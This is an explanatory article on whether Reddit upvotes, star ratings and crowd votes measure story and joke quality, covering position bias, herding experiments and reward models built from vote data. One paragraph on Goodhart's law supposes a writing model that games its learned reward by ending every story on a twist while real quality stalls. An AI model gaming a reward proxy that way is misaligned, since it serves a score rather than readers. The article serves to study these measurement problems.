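# Upvotes, ratings and crowd votes as measures of good creative writing and humour

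## Why creative and comic quality is hard to specify, and what is measured instead

Researchers often use existing crowd votes and ratings to measure how good a story is or how funny a joke is. Members of Reddit, a site made up of topic forums, vote posts up or down. Readers of book sites give star ratings, and magazine readers rate cartoon captions. Developers of AI language models also use these numbers to choose and train systems that write. The numbers are appealing because they are plentiful and because nobody has written down criteria that settle which of two stories is better or which of two jokes is funnier.

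A sensible checklist that asks whether a joke is original, clear and surprising can still score a bad joke above better ones. In one joke, a tenant reports a ghost in the flat and the landlord raises the rent to cover the extra occupant. In a second version, the landlord answers that the ghost complained first. Both pass the checklist. In a third, the landlord replies "trombone". This version is probably original, every word is clear, and no listener will expect the ending, so it scores higher than the other two even though it is barely a joke.

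A definition of a good joke could require the surprise to fit the set-up, and scholarly definitions of creativity have a similar requirement. Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller (2011), in *Consensual Assessment*, define a creative product as a novel and "appropriate, useful, correct, or valuable" response to an open-ended task. Those four adjectives differ in meaning. A joke can be appropriate for a wedding without being valuable, and some jokes are valuable because they are inappropriate. Simonton (2012), in *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, discusses definitions that add surprise as a third criterion, and notes that it is often hard to count the criteria in a definition because writers combine them. Kaufman and Baer (2012), in *Beyond New and Appropriate*, ask who should judge novelty and appropriateness, since an idea that seems original to an outsider may seem pedestrian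 to someone who knows the field. They add that clear standards of appropriateness are rare in creative work because people expect it to include the unexpected.

Even with a fixed audience, one task can have many good answers that are very different from each other. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) built a test of story judgement from a subreddit where users write fiction to a shared prompt. They observe that one prompt can yield "different yet equally valid stories". They read 50 pairs of stories in which one story had clearly more upvotes than the other. The winners often had a twist or a surprising joke, such as a tyrant queen who wins over her opponents by absurd politeness. Many losers felt dry, and one science-fiction story had too many characters for its length. Some losers had bad grammar or were incoherent, but these faults did not generally distinguish them from the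 winners. So checklist items that anyone could apply mechanically, such as correct grammar, do little to separate these stories, and items such as "has a good twist" need a judge.

The value of a creative work can also change with events outside it. Csikszentmihalyi (2014), in *The Systems Model of Creativity*, contrasts closed domains such as running or chess, where the criteria of excellence hardly change, with open ones such as art and poetry, which respond to outside events. Rupert Brooke's poems idealising war lost much of their value once people had seen what war was like in the First World War.

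People do agree about creative quality, often without being able to explain why. Hennessey and colleagues compare creativity with physical attractiveness. Observers must be responding to some features, but they can agree without listing them. Jeffries (2012), in *Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique*, likewise notes that judges may not know why a product strikes them as creative, but that their agreement can still serve as the basis for evaluation. It makes sense to measure people's verdicts if these are more consistent than the reasons behind them.

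### Judges in place of rules

The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi supplied the theory behind this move. In *Creativity and Genius* (1998), he argues that creativity arises between a person, a domain (a symbolic system such as poetry or mathematics) and a field (the people who organise the domain and decide what counts in it), rather than inside one person's mind. On this view, a poem becomes creative when the field accepts it.

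Who belongs to the field matters a great deal when counting votes. In one chapter, Csikszentmihalyi lists students, teachers, collectors, critics, historians, artists and museum visitors as members of the field of art. His later work, as quoted in California State University, Northridge's *Gatekeepers of the Creative Domains*, defines the field more narrowly as gatekeepers, such as critics, art teachers and curators. Reddit voters fit the first list far better than the second. In-Mind's *Creativity is More Than a Trait* adds that one society can contain many fields. On that view, a subreddit and a literary magazine could be two fields with different standards.

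Teresa Amabile, also a psychologist, turned the idea into a procedure in 1982, and it has become the standard form of direct judgement. Her consensual assessment technique rests on a definition that Cseh and Jeffries (2019), in *A Scattered CAT*, quote from her original paper: a product is creative to the extent that appropriate observers, meaning people familiar with the domain, independently agree that it is. A researcher collects poems, stories or collages made in response to the same task and gives them to a panel. Hennessey and colleagues set out the rules for the panel:

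- Judges have experience of the domain.
- They work alone, with no training and no criteria from the researcher.
- They rate the works against one another and not against the masterpieces of the form.
- Each judge sees the works in a different random order.
- When the task is new, judges also rate technical skill and, where it applies, aesthetic appeal, so that the researcher can check whether "creative" meant anything more than "well made" or "I liked it".

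The researcher then computes how far the judges agree. Amabile's original formula combines the number of judges, $n$, with the average correlation between any two of them, $r$:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}$$

A result of 0.70 or more usually counts as acceptable, and the average rating then becomes the work's score.

Agreement of this kind is reliability, whereas construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the quality it is said to capture. Hennessey and colleagues hold that the two coincide by definition in this technique, because a product is creative if appropriate judges agree that it is. Kaufman and Baer accept that only for expert judges. They remark that non-experts might agree that *Twilight* is the best film of the millennium, but that their consensus would not be evidence of film quality. The dispute is about which judges are appropriate, which the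 definition cannot settle.

Kaufman and Baer's own data show that a group's ratings can be reliable without being valid. They and their collaborators had more than 200 college students write poems and stories, and asked both experts and 106 other students to rate them. On the poems, the 106 students reached a reliability of 0.94, above the experts' 0.83, but random groups of ten students reached only 0.58. By the formula, a reliability of 0.58 with ten judges implies an average correlation of about 0.12 between any two students, and the same correlation with 106 judges implies a reliability of about 0.94. People who barely agree with one another can produce a very stable average if there are enough of them. The students' average ratings correlated with the experts' at just 0.22 for poems and 0.71 for short stories. Kaufman and Baer consider 0.71 possibly good enough for comparing groups but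 not for high-stakes verdicts on individuals. Any score built from thousands of votes will be stable in the same way, but that stability is not evidence that the score matches a poet's judgement of what makes a good poem.

The technique has weaknesses of its own. Cseh and Jeffries found published studies with as few as two judges and as many as 134, and no agreement on how much experience a judge needs. Comedy is an awkward case because some comic forms have no obvious experts. Kaufman and Baer mention captions, practical jokes and Twitter messages. Psychology graduate students agreed well with one another about the creativity of captions, but Kaufman and Baer call the validity of such ratings "more tentative" because there is no recognised expert panel to compare them with. A crowd's verdict on a joke is therefore harder to check than its verdict on a poem, but there may also be nobody with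 a better claim to judge the joke.

### Votes, ratings and selections

Numbers called "human preference" can be community scores or crowdsourced ratings. A community score, such as upvotes minus downvotes, likes or stars, comes from a platform's users, who choose what to read. A crowdsourced rating comes from many people who were asked to rate particular items. To check their system on new machine-written stories, for example, Fein and colleagues recruited 46 crowd-workers in the United States and Britain and had 10 to 13 of them compare each pair. Both kinds of number come from ordinary readers, but a low community score may mean only that few people opened the text, while a low crowdsourced rating means that people read it and disliked it.

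In expert curation, editors, juries or other trained judges select the best works from a pool, as when a magazine picks its stories or a prize committee names a winner. Like consensual assessment, it relies on qualified people, but these judges may confer, and they produce a short list of winners rather than a rating for every entry.

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separates these sources in a collection of 317 million judgements on 2.8 million texts. The collection includes community votes, expert curation and gatekeeper verdicts, which are yes-or-no decisions on each submission, such as a moderator's removal of a post. The researchers call all three "found judgements" because they observed which texts were rewarded and did not ask anyone to compare texts. Crowdsourced ratings and consensual assessment, by contrast, are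 elicited by researchers. People make found judgements for their own reasons, in the setting the text was meant for, which is an advantage, but these judgements also reflect everything else about that setting.

Each of these numbers is a proxy that researchers measure in place of creative or comic quality. Expert curation is also a proxy, but it relies on better-informed people.

### From votes to a trained score

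Raw vote counts are hard to compare across prompts because a popular prompt brings more votes to every story under it. Researchers therefore convert the counts into preference pairs, each made up of two texts answering the same prompt, with one labelled as preferred. Suppose three stories answer one prompt. Story A is posted at 9 a.m. and gets 40 upvotes, B is posted at noon and gets 120, and C is posted at 3 p.m. and gets 44. All three meet the minimum of 10 upvotes set by Fein and colleagues. The researchers then drop any pair in which the gap is less than a quarter of the winner's count, which removes C against A because they are only 4 votes apart. They also require the winner to be the later post, since an earlier story has had longer to collect votes, and this removes B against C. The only remaining pair is B against A, with B labelled as preferred. The label doesn't record the size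 of the lead, so 1,200 votes against 40 would produce the same label as 120 against 40.

A reward model is a model trained on many such pairs to give any text a score, $r$, that predicts which text people prefer. The usual recipe takes a language model, adds a final layer that outputs a single number, and links the numbers to choices with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

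$$P(\text{B preferred to A}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_B-r_A)}}$$

If the model gives B a score of 1.5 and A a score of 0.5, the difference is 1 and the predicted probability that readers prefer B is about 0.73. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the actual winner. Here B won, so the penalty is about 0.31. If the scores had been reversed, B's probability would have been 0.27 and the penalty 1.31, and the training step would have changed the model's weights more to raise B's score and lower A's. After training on tens of thousands of pairs, the model can score a story that nobody has voted on. Only the differences between scores matter, because adding ten to every score changes no prediction.

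The formula gives each text one number, as if all readers shared one taste. If B gets 60 of 100 votes, the best-fitting difference between the two texts' numbers is about 0.41, whether all 100 readers lean mildly towards B or 60 love it and 40 cannot stand it.

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to grade a text or choose the better of two, and it needs no training on votes. Such judges can favour a text because of its position in the prompt, so Fein and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results. A generative reward model falls between the two designs. It learns from preference pairs but gives its verdict in text, sometimes after writing out its reasoning.

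*Beyond Correctness* (2025) tests models on 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese, labelled with human annotators' preferences. Both texts in each pair are grammatical and factually accurate, and they match in length. Reward models that output a single score picked the preferred text 52.7% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Generative reward models that reason first reached 81.8%, though the accuracy of both types varied widely by genre. The 52.7% figure suggests that much of what single-score models ordinarily detect is correctness and length, which a checklist could also assess.

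### Four questions for any score

Whether a community score can be used as a measure of quality depends on what went into it. The same four questions apply to stories, jokes, captions and books.

People upvote out of amusement, agreement, gratitude or loyalty to a writer they follow, so a score may not record liking. Even sincere liking is not the same as a judgement of quality. Consensual assessment handles this by asking judges to rate creativity, skill and appeal separately. A vote total merges the three, and nobody can separate them from the total alone.

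When groups with different tastes rate the same work, the average mostly reflects whichever group voted most. In film studies reported by Kaufman and Baer, ratings from sites where the public scores films correlated at 0.72 with professional critics' ratings and at 0.65 with those of 129 college students, while the students' and critics' ratings correlated at only 0.43. The public on those sites seems to fall between novices and experts, and Kaufman and Baer suspect that many of the voters are keen amateurs. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) models each reader's preferences from features of the text and finds a similar split in fiction, with readers falling into distinct profiles that correlate strongly with expertise.

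Ratings can reflect the circumstances of a work as well as its quality, and even small pieces of context can shift them. In a 1994 experiment by Hennessey, undergraduates rated collages by children and adults. Some learned the makers' ages, some received false ages and some received none. Raters with any age information, true or false, gave higher creativity ratings than raters without it. There were only 33 judges, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Their conditions were also far more controlled than those on Reddit, where readers can see how a post is doing before they vote. Experiments on herding, the tendency of visible earlier votes to change later ones, measure how much this affects votes.

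A score can track quality well among texts that people wrote for their own reasons, but stop tracking it when a writer or a model starts to optimise for the score. Economists call this Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target. For example, twists are common among the winning stories that Fein and colleagues read, so a model trained to raise its predicted votes might learn to end every story on a twist. Its score could keep rising long after readers had begun to see each twist coming. This is called over-optimisation, where a proxy is pushed so hard that it keeps rising while the quality it stood for stops rising or falls. Good agreement between votes and expert opinion on existing stories does not rule this out, because the stories that would expose the gap do not exist until someone trains a model to write them.

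## What a vote records besides liking

A post's score on Reddit is its upvotes minus its downvotes. Which posts people see and vote on depends on the order of the page, which depends on when each post went up and how many votes it already has. The score therefore reflects both how many people saw the post and what share of them liked it. A researcher who downloads the score usually has no count of viewers, so they cannot separate the two.

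### How two equally liked posts end far apart

Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, gives the "hot score" by which each subreddit ordered its posts in 2014:

$$\text{hot score}=\log(u-d)-\frac{\text{age}}{750}$$

Here $u$ and $d$ are the post's upvotes and downvotes, and its age is in minutes. With logarithms to base 10, going from 1 net vote to 10 raises a post as much as going from 10 to 100, so the earliest votes count the most. A post also loses one point every 750 minutes (12.5 hours), so it needs ten times the net votes of a post 12.5 hours younger to stay level with it.

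Suppose photograph A is posted to a subreddit at 9 a.m. and photograph B to the same subreddit at 10 a.m. One in ten viewers of each photograph upvotes it, and nobody downvotes. The viewer numbers below are made up, except that the top post gets four times as many viewers as the tenth, a ratio that comes from real browsing records.

| Hour | People who look at A | Upvotes for A | People who look at B | Upvotes for B |
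|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–10 | 50 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 10–11 | 400 | 40 | 100 | 10 |
| 11–12 | 400 | 40 | 20 | 2 |
| Total | 850 | 85 | 120 | 12 |

Photograph A has 5 votes and is at the top of the page when photograph B is posted, with no votes, in tenth place. By 11 a.m. A has 45 votes and B has 10. In the ranking formula, A's lead in votes is worth 0.65, while B gains only 0.08 for being an hour younger. Other posts then push B onto the second page, where hardly anyone looks. By noon A has seven times B's score, although the same share of viewers liked each photograph and nobody copied anyone else's vote.

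The gap in the table comes entirely from position bias, the extra attention and votes that an item gets from being higher on the page or earlier. Herding would widen the gap. If A's visible score persuaded 12% of its viewers to upvote after the first hour, instead of 10%, A would finish on 101. Some comedy sites hide the tally while voting is open, which prevents herding on the tally but doesn't remove position bias. The rule that the winner of a preference pair must be the later post would discard this pair, because A was posted first.

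### Who looks and who votes

Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger (2017), in *Consumers and Curators*, measured how attention falls off down the page. They recruited 309 registered Reddit users to install a browser extension that logged their clicks, page loads and votes on the site for a year. The users were about four times as likely to interact with the top post as with the tenth. Interaction dropped sharply again between the 25th and 26th posts, where Reddit's first page ended.

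About half of the participants voted in less than 1% of their interactions with the site. They were volunteers with accounts, so they may not be typical, and casual visitors may vote even less. An earlier paper, *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (Glenski, Johnston and Weninger, 2015), estimates that roughly 0.25% of daily visitors vote. A score therefore reflects the taste of a small group who chose to vote.

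Those who did vote often had not opened the post they were voting on. In the browsing logs, participants voted on 41,540 posts and had opened neither the content nor the comments of 30,421 of them (73%). Many of these votes must have been reactions to the title, perhaps with a small preview picture. The figure does not apply directly to stories posted as comments under a prompt, because readers have to open the thread to find them. But the extension recorded clicks, so we cannot tell from the logs whether someone read a long comment to the end.

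A natural experiment on Hacker News, a similar site for technology links, comes close to the invented example of A and B. Stoddard selected articles that entered the site's main ranking with exactly three upvotes within half an hour of submission. These articles had the same number of votes and were nearly the same age, so their starting page depended mostly on which other articles were up at that moment. Articles that began on the first page ended with a median of 35 votes, compared with 5 for the second page and 4 for the third.

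Upvotes on comments also partly reflect how early the comments were posted. *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation* (Ye, Grogan and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to grade about 3.16 million comments from mental-health subreddits on seven criteria, such as relevance, clarity and empathy. Comments from the first half-hour after a post got lower grades on average than those from the next half-hour, but the earliest comments under a post received the largest share of its upvotes.

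Early comments get some of that advantage because they are there for more visitors. To find out how much, Ye and colleagues simulated voters who arrived at a steady rate and picked at random among the comments already posted. The simulated votes also favoured early comments, but by less than the real votes did. The researchers think the ranking probably accounts for the rest. Reddit breaks ties between comments in favour of the older one, so a small head start continues to help. Under the real ranking, the top tenth of comments had lower average grades than the next tenth. When the researchers broke ties at random instead, the top tenth had the higher average.

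Across all comments, the correlation between rank by votes and grade was only about 0.08. Votes may still be informative, because a language model produced the grades by averaging scores for seven qualities of good advice. A short, funny reply that every reader enjoyed would score badly on most of them.

### What the first votes do

Nobody can rerun a day on Reddit to see whether the same posts would win again, but Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts did something close to this with music in 2006. As Stoddard describes the experiment, visitors to a website could listen to songs by unknown artists and download the ones they liked. The site randomly assigned each visitor to one of nine separate versions. Eight versions ranked songs by their downloads in that version and showed the counts. The ninth showed songs in random order without counts, so downloads there came from independent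 judgements, meaning judgements people make without seeing others' ratings or having a ranking decide what they see.

Songs with the largest share of downloads in one version went almost unnoticed in another. Better-liked songs did better on average, and the very best and very worst ranked roughly where they belonged. For the songs in between, success in one version did not reliably predict success in another. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) summarises a later experiment in which Salganik and Watts reversed the true popularity order, and over time some of the false popularity became real.

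The crowd may have had more influence on what people listened to than on what they liked. Stoddard cites Krumme and colleagues, who reanalysed the music data and found that other people's downloads affected which songs a visitor chose to play, but not how likely the visitor was to download a song after listening to it. If the same holds on Reddit, popular posts mainly gain viewers, and those viewers still judge for themselves. But the music site let people download a song after hearing it, whereas many Reddit users vote without opening the post, so they have less experience of their own to weigh against the crowd's opinion.

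Glenski and Weninger tested the effect of a single vote on live Reddit posts. Between September 2013 and January 2014, their program picked the newest post every two minutes and gave it an upvote, a downvote or nothing, at random. Votes were delayed by up to an hour. Four days later the program recorded the final score, and the researchers subtracted their own vote. Across the 93,019 posts, one random upvote raised the final score by 11.02% on average, and one random downvote lowered it by 5.15%.

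The random votes barely changed a typical post's score. In their 2015 account of the same posts, Glenski and colleagues reported a median score of 2 with or without the random upvote, and 1 after a random downvote. The average rose because a few posts reached very high scores. A post with the extra upvote was 24.6% more likely than an untouched one to reach a score of 2,000. Anyone who collects the highest-scoring posts as examples of quality is therefore choosing from the posts where the random vote had most of its effect.

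Glenski and Weninger got a different result when they ran the same test on 96,486 comments (the count in their table; their introduction gives 128,316). A random upvote did not significantly change the average final score, but a random downvote cut it by 37.4%. They suspect that the downvote hid comments from readers. Reddit displayed only the top 200 comments in a thread by default, so one early downvote in a busy thread could push a comment out of sight.

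These results conflict with an experiment published in 2013 by Lev Muchnik and colleagues, which Glenski and Weninger also describe. On a smaller social news site, a single upvote on a comment significantly raised its final score, and a single downvote had little effect. The site listed comments by time, not votes, so a downvote could not move a comment down the page. That difference could explain why downvotes had a much larger negative effect on Reddit.

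Ranking by votes does not explain why the experiment found no effect of upvotes on Reddit comments, since a higher rank should have added to any herding. Glenski and Weninger note that their program chose new comments on posts that were already rising. Some of these comments may have been replies to prominent ones, and so had many readers whatever their own score. They did not record each comment's position, so they could not check this. Muchnik's upvote result is clearer evidence of herding, because votes did not decide the order of comments on that site. The Reddit experiment is a better guide to how scores change on sites where votes do affect the order.

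People seem not to notice this influence on themselves. In a survey that Glenski and Weninger cite, Reddit users reported that other people's votes had little effect on their own.

### Separating herding from position and from quality

Unless researchers assign some early votes at random, herding is hard to distinguish from quality. A good answer attracts votes in its first hour and more on the second day because it is good. In an ordinary regression of later votes on early votes, this pattern will look like influence.

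Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019), in *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, studied Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that sorts answers by votes. To try to separate the effects of an answer's early votes and position from the effect of its quality, they used an instrumental variable, which is something that affects the suspected cause and influences the outcome only through that cause. Their instrument was how soon an answer appeared relative to the others. A first regression predicted each answer's early votes and position from this timing. A second estimated how later votes depended on those predictions, which should reflect only the part of the early advantage that came from timing, not quality.

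Compared with these estimates, ordinary regression had overstated the effect of early votes by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3 and understated the effect of position by a factor of up to 1.9. Much of what looks like herding in ordinary vote data may therefore be voters responding to quality, while a place near the top brings in more votes than it seems to. Dev and colleagues also found that votes depend on who wrote the answer. Gold badges, which the site awards to few users and displays beside their names, brought in extra votes, and ordinary regression had understated this effect too.

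The method assumes that speed affects later votes only through early votes and position, which the data cannot confirm. A fast answer might be shorter, or come from someone who knows the subject well. Dev and colleagues include the answerer's reputation in the model to reduce the effect of expertise, but they accept that reputation is an imperfect measure of it. Unlike jokes and stories, answers on Stack Exchange can be right or wrong, so the effects may not be the same size for creative writing.

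### Reddit scores against independent judgements

These studies all show that things other than liking affect votes, but they don't show how much the final score still reflects liking. Glenski, Stoddard and colleagues (2018) tested this in *GuessTheKarma* by asking people who could not see the scores.

The researchers built a web game named after karma, Reddit's word for points. Players saw two images from the same subreddit side by side, each with its original title. They picked the one they preferred and guessed which had received more upvotes. The game revealed the scores after both answers, and each round had ten pairs. The researchers added the guessing to make the game fun, and used the preferences to measure what people like. In about a week in early 2017, 2,660 people played and made 20,674 preference judgements on 400 pairs, or roughly 50 per pair.

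The images came from eight subreddits, with 50 pairs from each. The researchers sorted posts into four bands by score within their subreddit: the top 5%, the next 20%, the next 25% and the bottom half. Every pair contained at least one image from the top two bands, because test players had complained that pairs of low-scoring images were unfair.

The image with the higher Reddit score won the majority in 68.0% of pairs, with a margin of error of 4.6 points, against 50% for guessing. View counts from Imgur, which hosted many of the images, predicted the winner about as well, at 64.7%. When an image from the top 5% met one from the bottom half, the higher-scoring image won nearly 90% of the time. The researchers conclude that score differences within the top quarter are not meaningful. They also warn that the 90% figure is less certain than the 68% because they had few pairs with very large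 score gaps.

Some of the shortfall arises because the players were almost evenly split on many pairs. Suppose 52% of all viewers prefer one image. A sample of 50 players would still favour the other about a third of the time, and even a perfect measure of taste would then look wrong. Reddit's scores matched the majority more often as agreement among players increased, from about 60% of pairs at low agreement to about 75% at high agreement. But in some pairs, the Reddit score favoured one image even though almost all the players preferred the other.

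Individual players preferred the higher-scoring image only 54.0% of the time, but they correctly guessed which image had more upvotes 60.6% of the time. They may have recognised things that Reddit rewards but they don't care for themselves, or they may have allowed for their own unusual tastes. Heavy Reddit users guessed no better than people who never used the site.

The humour pairs in the test came from the subreddit r/funny, which supplied 50 pairs and 3,090 judgements. With 50 pairs, an accuracy near 68% would have a margin of error of about 13 points either way, too wide to show whether votes track funniness better or worse than they track the appeal of a landscape photograph. Glenski and colleagues found that scores from larger subreddits were less accurate, perhaps because more posts there compete for a few visible places, but they caution against reading much into a trend across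 eight subreddits.

The players were not the original voters. Many came from a subreddit about web games, and they judged the images months or years after the votes, so the votes could fit the original community's taste at the time better than the players' taste. The researchers also point out that the game only works if guessing is neither too easy nor hopeless. If the scores had matched taste perfectly or not at all, too few people might have played to show it.

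### Worth less than a poll of three

In *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) went back to these judgements to find out how many independent people you would have to ask to learn as much as you can from the Reddit votes. They call this number rater equivalence. Two of them, Paul Resnick and Tim Weninger, had also worked on the game.

They object to using the majority vote as the correct answer in matters of taste, because a pair that splits 51 to 49 then counts the same as one that splits 99 to 1, and the minority is counted as mistaken. Of jokes, they write that "humor is in the eye of the beholder". They therefore check a score against one person at a time and average the results.

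The calculation goes as follows:

1. Set aside one player's choice on a pair of images.
2. Take the choices of a few other players on that pair and turn them into a probability that the set-aside player chose the left image. If a "left, left, right" split went with a further vote for the left image in 70% of other pairs, the forecast is 70%.
3. Penalise the forecast by the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the actual choice, the same kind of penalty used to train a reward model.
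4. Average the penalty over many pairs and players, for polls of one person, two people and so on.
5. Do the same with a forecast based on Reddit, and find the size of poll that performs equally well.

The Reddit forecast was 57.8% for the left image when it had more net votes and 42.8% when it had fewer. Always forecasting 50% gives an average logarithmic penalty of exactly 1 in base 2, and the Reddit forecast lowers this only to about 0.98. Although most of the images had hundreds or thousands of votes, the forecast performs as well as a poll of 2.39 people, better than asking two people and worse than asking three.

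A thousand votes can be such weak evidence because the voters did not form their opinions independently. Most of them found the image through the same ranking and saw the same score. Adding more votes averages out the quirks of individual voters, but not the effect of good luck in the first hour, which influences all the later votes.

The result depends on how the small poll's answers are turned into forecasts. A cruder method forecasts near-certainty after one person's choice, and the penalty for confident mistakes is so heavy that a poll using it needs 11.41 people to match Reddit. Resnick and colleagues prefer the lower figure, since a sensible pollster would not be so sure after asking one person. They also applied their preferred method to a program that detects personal attacks in Wikipedia comments and, after adjusting its probabilities, rated it equal to 7.63 people.

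The reanalysis also uses only which image scored higher, not by how much, although the game had shown that large gaps are much more informative than small ones. A forecast that used the size of the gap could well beat three people on the extreme pairs. But a preference pair records only which text won, so 2.39 is the more relevant figure for this kind of label, at least where many of the pairs have similar scores.

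### Why popularity can still track quality

Stoddard had earlier reached a more favourable verdict on votes. He recorded the position and votes of articles on Reddit and Hacker News every ten minutes for about two weeks in 2014. Because the same article appears at different positions over its life, a statistical model can estimate separately how many votes a position brings and how many the article itself attracts. His full model for the number of votes $v$ that article $i$ receives in one interval is:

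$$v_i\sim\text{Poisson}\left(e^{\,p+q_i+\beta_1\cdot\text{age}+\beta_2\cdot\log(\text{score})}\right)$$

A Poisson distribution describes random counts around an average, and the expression in brackets is that average. The term $p$ is the article's position on the page, $q_i$ is its own appeal, and the last two terms account for fading interest and for voters following the visible score. The estimate of $q_i$ then gives the score the article would have reached if the same number of people had seen every article.

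Stoddard checked the method by fitting a variant of it to the eight ranked versions of the music site and predicting downloads in the ninth, where the order was random. The predictions closely matched the actual downloads, apart from a constant factor. On the news sites, the correlation between estimated quality and actual score ranged from 0.54 on r/worldnews to 0.80 on Hacker News, with r/pics and r/videos both at 0.63. Mediocre articles seldom became the most popular.

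These correlations are close to the 68% from the game once they are on the same scale. If popularity and quality both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.63 means that the more popular of two randomly chosen posts is also the better one about 72% of the time. The figure is 69% for a correlation of 0.54 and 80% for 0.80. Most pairs in the game had fairly similar scores, which makes them harder than random pairs, so 68% is about what one would expect. One can reasonably call this relationship strong for finding the best few posts of the week, but it is weak for deciding which of two successful posts is better.

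The two studies also cover different posts. Stoddard could only estimate quality for articles that stayed visible long enough to collect votes. Of the roughly 5,000 articles posted to Hacker News while he was recording, only 1,500 reached the main ranking. He cites a study by Eric Gilbert, who found that more than half of the popular images on Reddit had been submitted before and ignored. A high score is therefore better evidence of whether people like a post than a low score is.

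His measure of quality also comes from the votes. It corrects for position, but it still includes the effects of any unusual tastes among Reddit voters and any votes cast on a title without opening the post. The game used outside judges, so it is the stronger test of whether votes reflect what people in general prefer.

Neither study tested prose. The items in the game were images with short titles, and players took less than half a minute on average to respond. The other experiments used songs, links, answers and advice. Reading several stories takes much longer than glancing at several pictures, so readers may rely even more on whatever is at the top. Tastes may also differ more. Glenski and colleagues discuss a YouTube study in which viewers did not reliably agree on which of two videos was better, even when one had far more views. They suggest that interest in a video's topic may have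 mattered more to viewers than how well it was made. Readers could similarly disagree about a science fiction story because some love the genre and others hate it.

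## Story upvotes on Reddit as labels for good writing

On the subreddit r/WritingPrompts, one user posts a premise and others reply with short fiction. One prompt asked for a story of 50 words or fewer with a twist ending. In one reply, a singer takes her bow to thunderous applause, then opens the shampoo and washes her hair. This reply got more upvotes than one in which Satan defeats God for good and smears his blood on the walls of an asylum. Fein and colleagues print the two replies as a sample pair from LitBench, their test of story judgement.

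By 2025, the forum had 18.9 million subscribers and more than a million stories, according to Fein and colleagues. It appeals to researchers because all stories under a prompt attempt the same task, and readers have already given each one a score. But the stories are comments, so their scores also depend on when they were posted and where they appeared on the page.

Chen, Vo and colleagues (2022) note in *StoryER* that fantastical stories on the forum usually get more upvotes than others, and that few readers comment on poor stories. Researchers reduce the bias towards fantastical stories by comparing only stories that answer the same prompt, although one reply can still be more fantastical than another.

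### Stanford Human Preferences and StoryER

LitBench takes its basic method from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which Kawin Ethayarajh, Heidi Zhang and colleagues released in 2023. That dataset contains advice and explanations, not fiction. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes it as 385,000 preferences from 18 subreddits, on topics from cooking to legal advice. Each preference compares two comments under the same post, and a comment counts as preferred only if it was posted later and still scored higher. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that this rule stops older comments from winning just because they have been visible for longer.

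The time rule does not control for comment length. *Data Checklist* (2024) tested how much a model could learn from these pairs with and without information about length. Some of the signal came only from which comment was longer, but some remained when both comments were the same length.

Upvote labels have a mixed record in training. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) trained assistant models on several sources of human data. Adding more data from HelpSteer3 steadily improved the results, but with Stanford Human Preferences, performance levelled off or fell, and it dropped below the untrained model in every model family. The paper attributes this partly to the labels, which come from Reddit scores rather than instructed annotators, and partly to style, because forum comments do not read like an assistant's replies. The style problem matters less for fiction, where a good Reddit story is close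 to what researchers want, but the doubt about the labels still applies.

Chen and colleagues collected 193,842 stories from r/WritingPrompts and removed those from the last few months, which had not had time to gather votes. They kept stories of 200 to 800 words and made 116,971 pairs, each with two stories written for the same prompt, one with at least 50 upvotes and one with zero or fewer.

The wide gap avoids near-ties, but a score of zero is weak evidence that a story is bad. *VPO* (2024) explains that the scores in Stanford Human Preferences are upvotes minus downvotes, plus one. If the StoryER counts work the same way, a story at zero has one more downvote than upvotes, which a single reader could have caused within minutes. Chen and colleagues also did not require the winning story to have been posted later, so many winners may have had more time to collect votes.

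The trained model picked the higher-voted story in 73.9% of test pairs. Two earlier programs, designed to spot incoherent stories, picked it in 48.7% and 53.1% of pairs, about the same as guessing. Coherence evidently explains little about votes on human-written stories, most of which are coherent.

To check that votes reflect what readers like, Chen and colleagues had eight crowd-workers rate each of 400 stories from 1 to 5. Half the stories had many upvotes and half had few. The researchers then kept only the 100 stories in each group whose ratings varied least. Among these, the highly upvoted stories got higher ratings, which the researchers regard as proof. The check left out the stories that raters disagreed about most, whose vote totals are the hardest to interpret. The model's scores had a correlation of 0.58 with the average ratings of the 200 remaining stories, and the correlation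 would probably have been lower across all 400.

The model gave low scores to good writing from outside Reddit. On a scale from 0 to 1, highly upvoted Reddit stories averaged 0.69 and poorly upvoted ones 0.35, while fairy tales averaged 0.23, children's books 0.32 and a large collection of other books 0.29. Long books might score low because they don't read like a complete short reply, but that doesn't explain the result for fairy tales, which were short. A model trained on one forum's votes learns only that forum's criteria, and Chen and colleagues suggest that readers apply different criteria to different styles of writing.

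### LitBench's filters

Fein and colleagues published LitBench in 2025 and presented a revised version in March 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference. The dataset has 43,827 training pairs, mostly from stories posted between 2014 and 2022, and 2,480 test pairs from 2023 onwards. Pairs had to pass five filters to be included. The split by date makes it less likely that the test stories were in the models' original training data.

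LitBench only includes stories with at least 10 upvotes. Below that, a few friends or one hostile reader could decide which story wins a comparison. The minimum also removes stories that hardly anyone saw and most of those that readers disliked. LitBench therefore compares stories that all appealed to some readers, which is harder than separating StoryER's popular stories from its unpopular ones. It also means the training data contains no stories that readers rejected outright.

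Fein and colleagues also drop stories of fewer than 50 words, which they found too short to be typical of fiction, and stories of more than 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,500 English words). A pair can still match a 60-word story with one of 1,400 words.

The gap in upvotes must also be at least 25% of the winner's upvotes. A pair with 10 and 13 upvotes is excluded because the gap of 3 is only 23% of 13, but a pair with 10 and 14 is kept because the gap of 4 is 29% of 14. So no winning story in LitBench has fewer than 14 upvotes.

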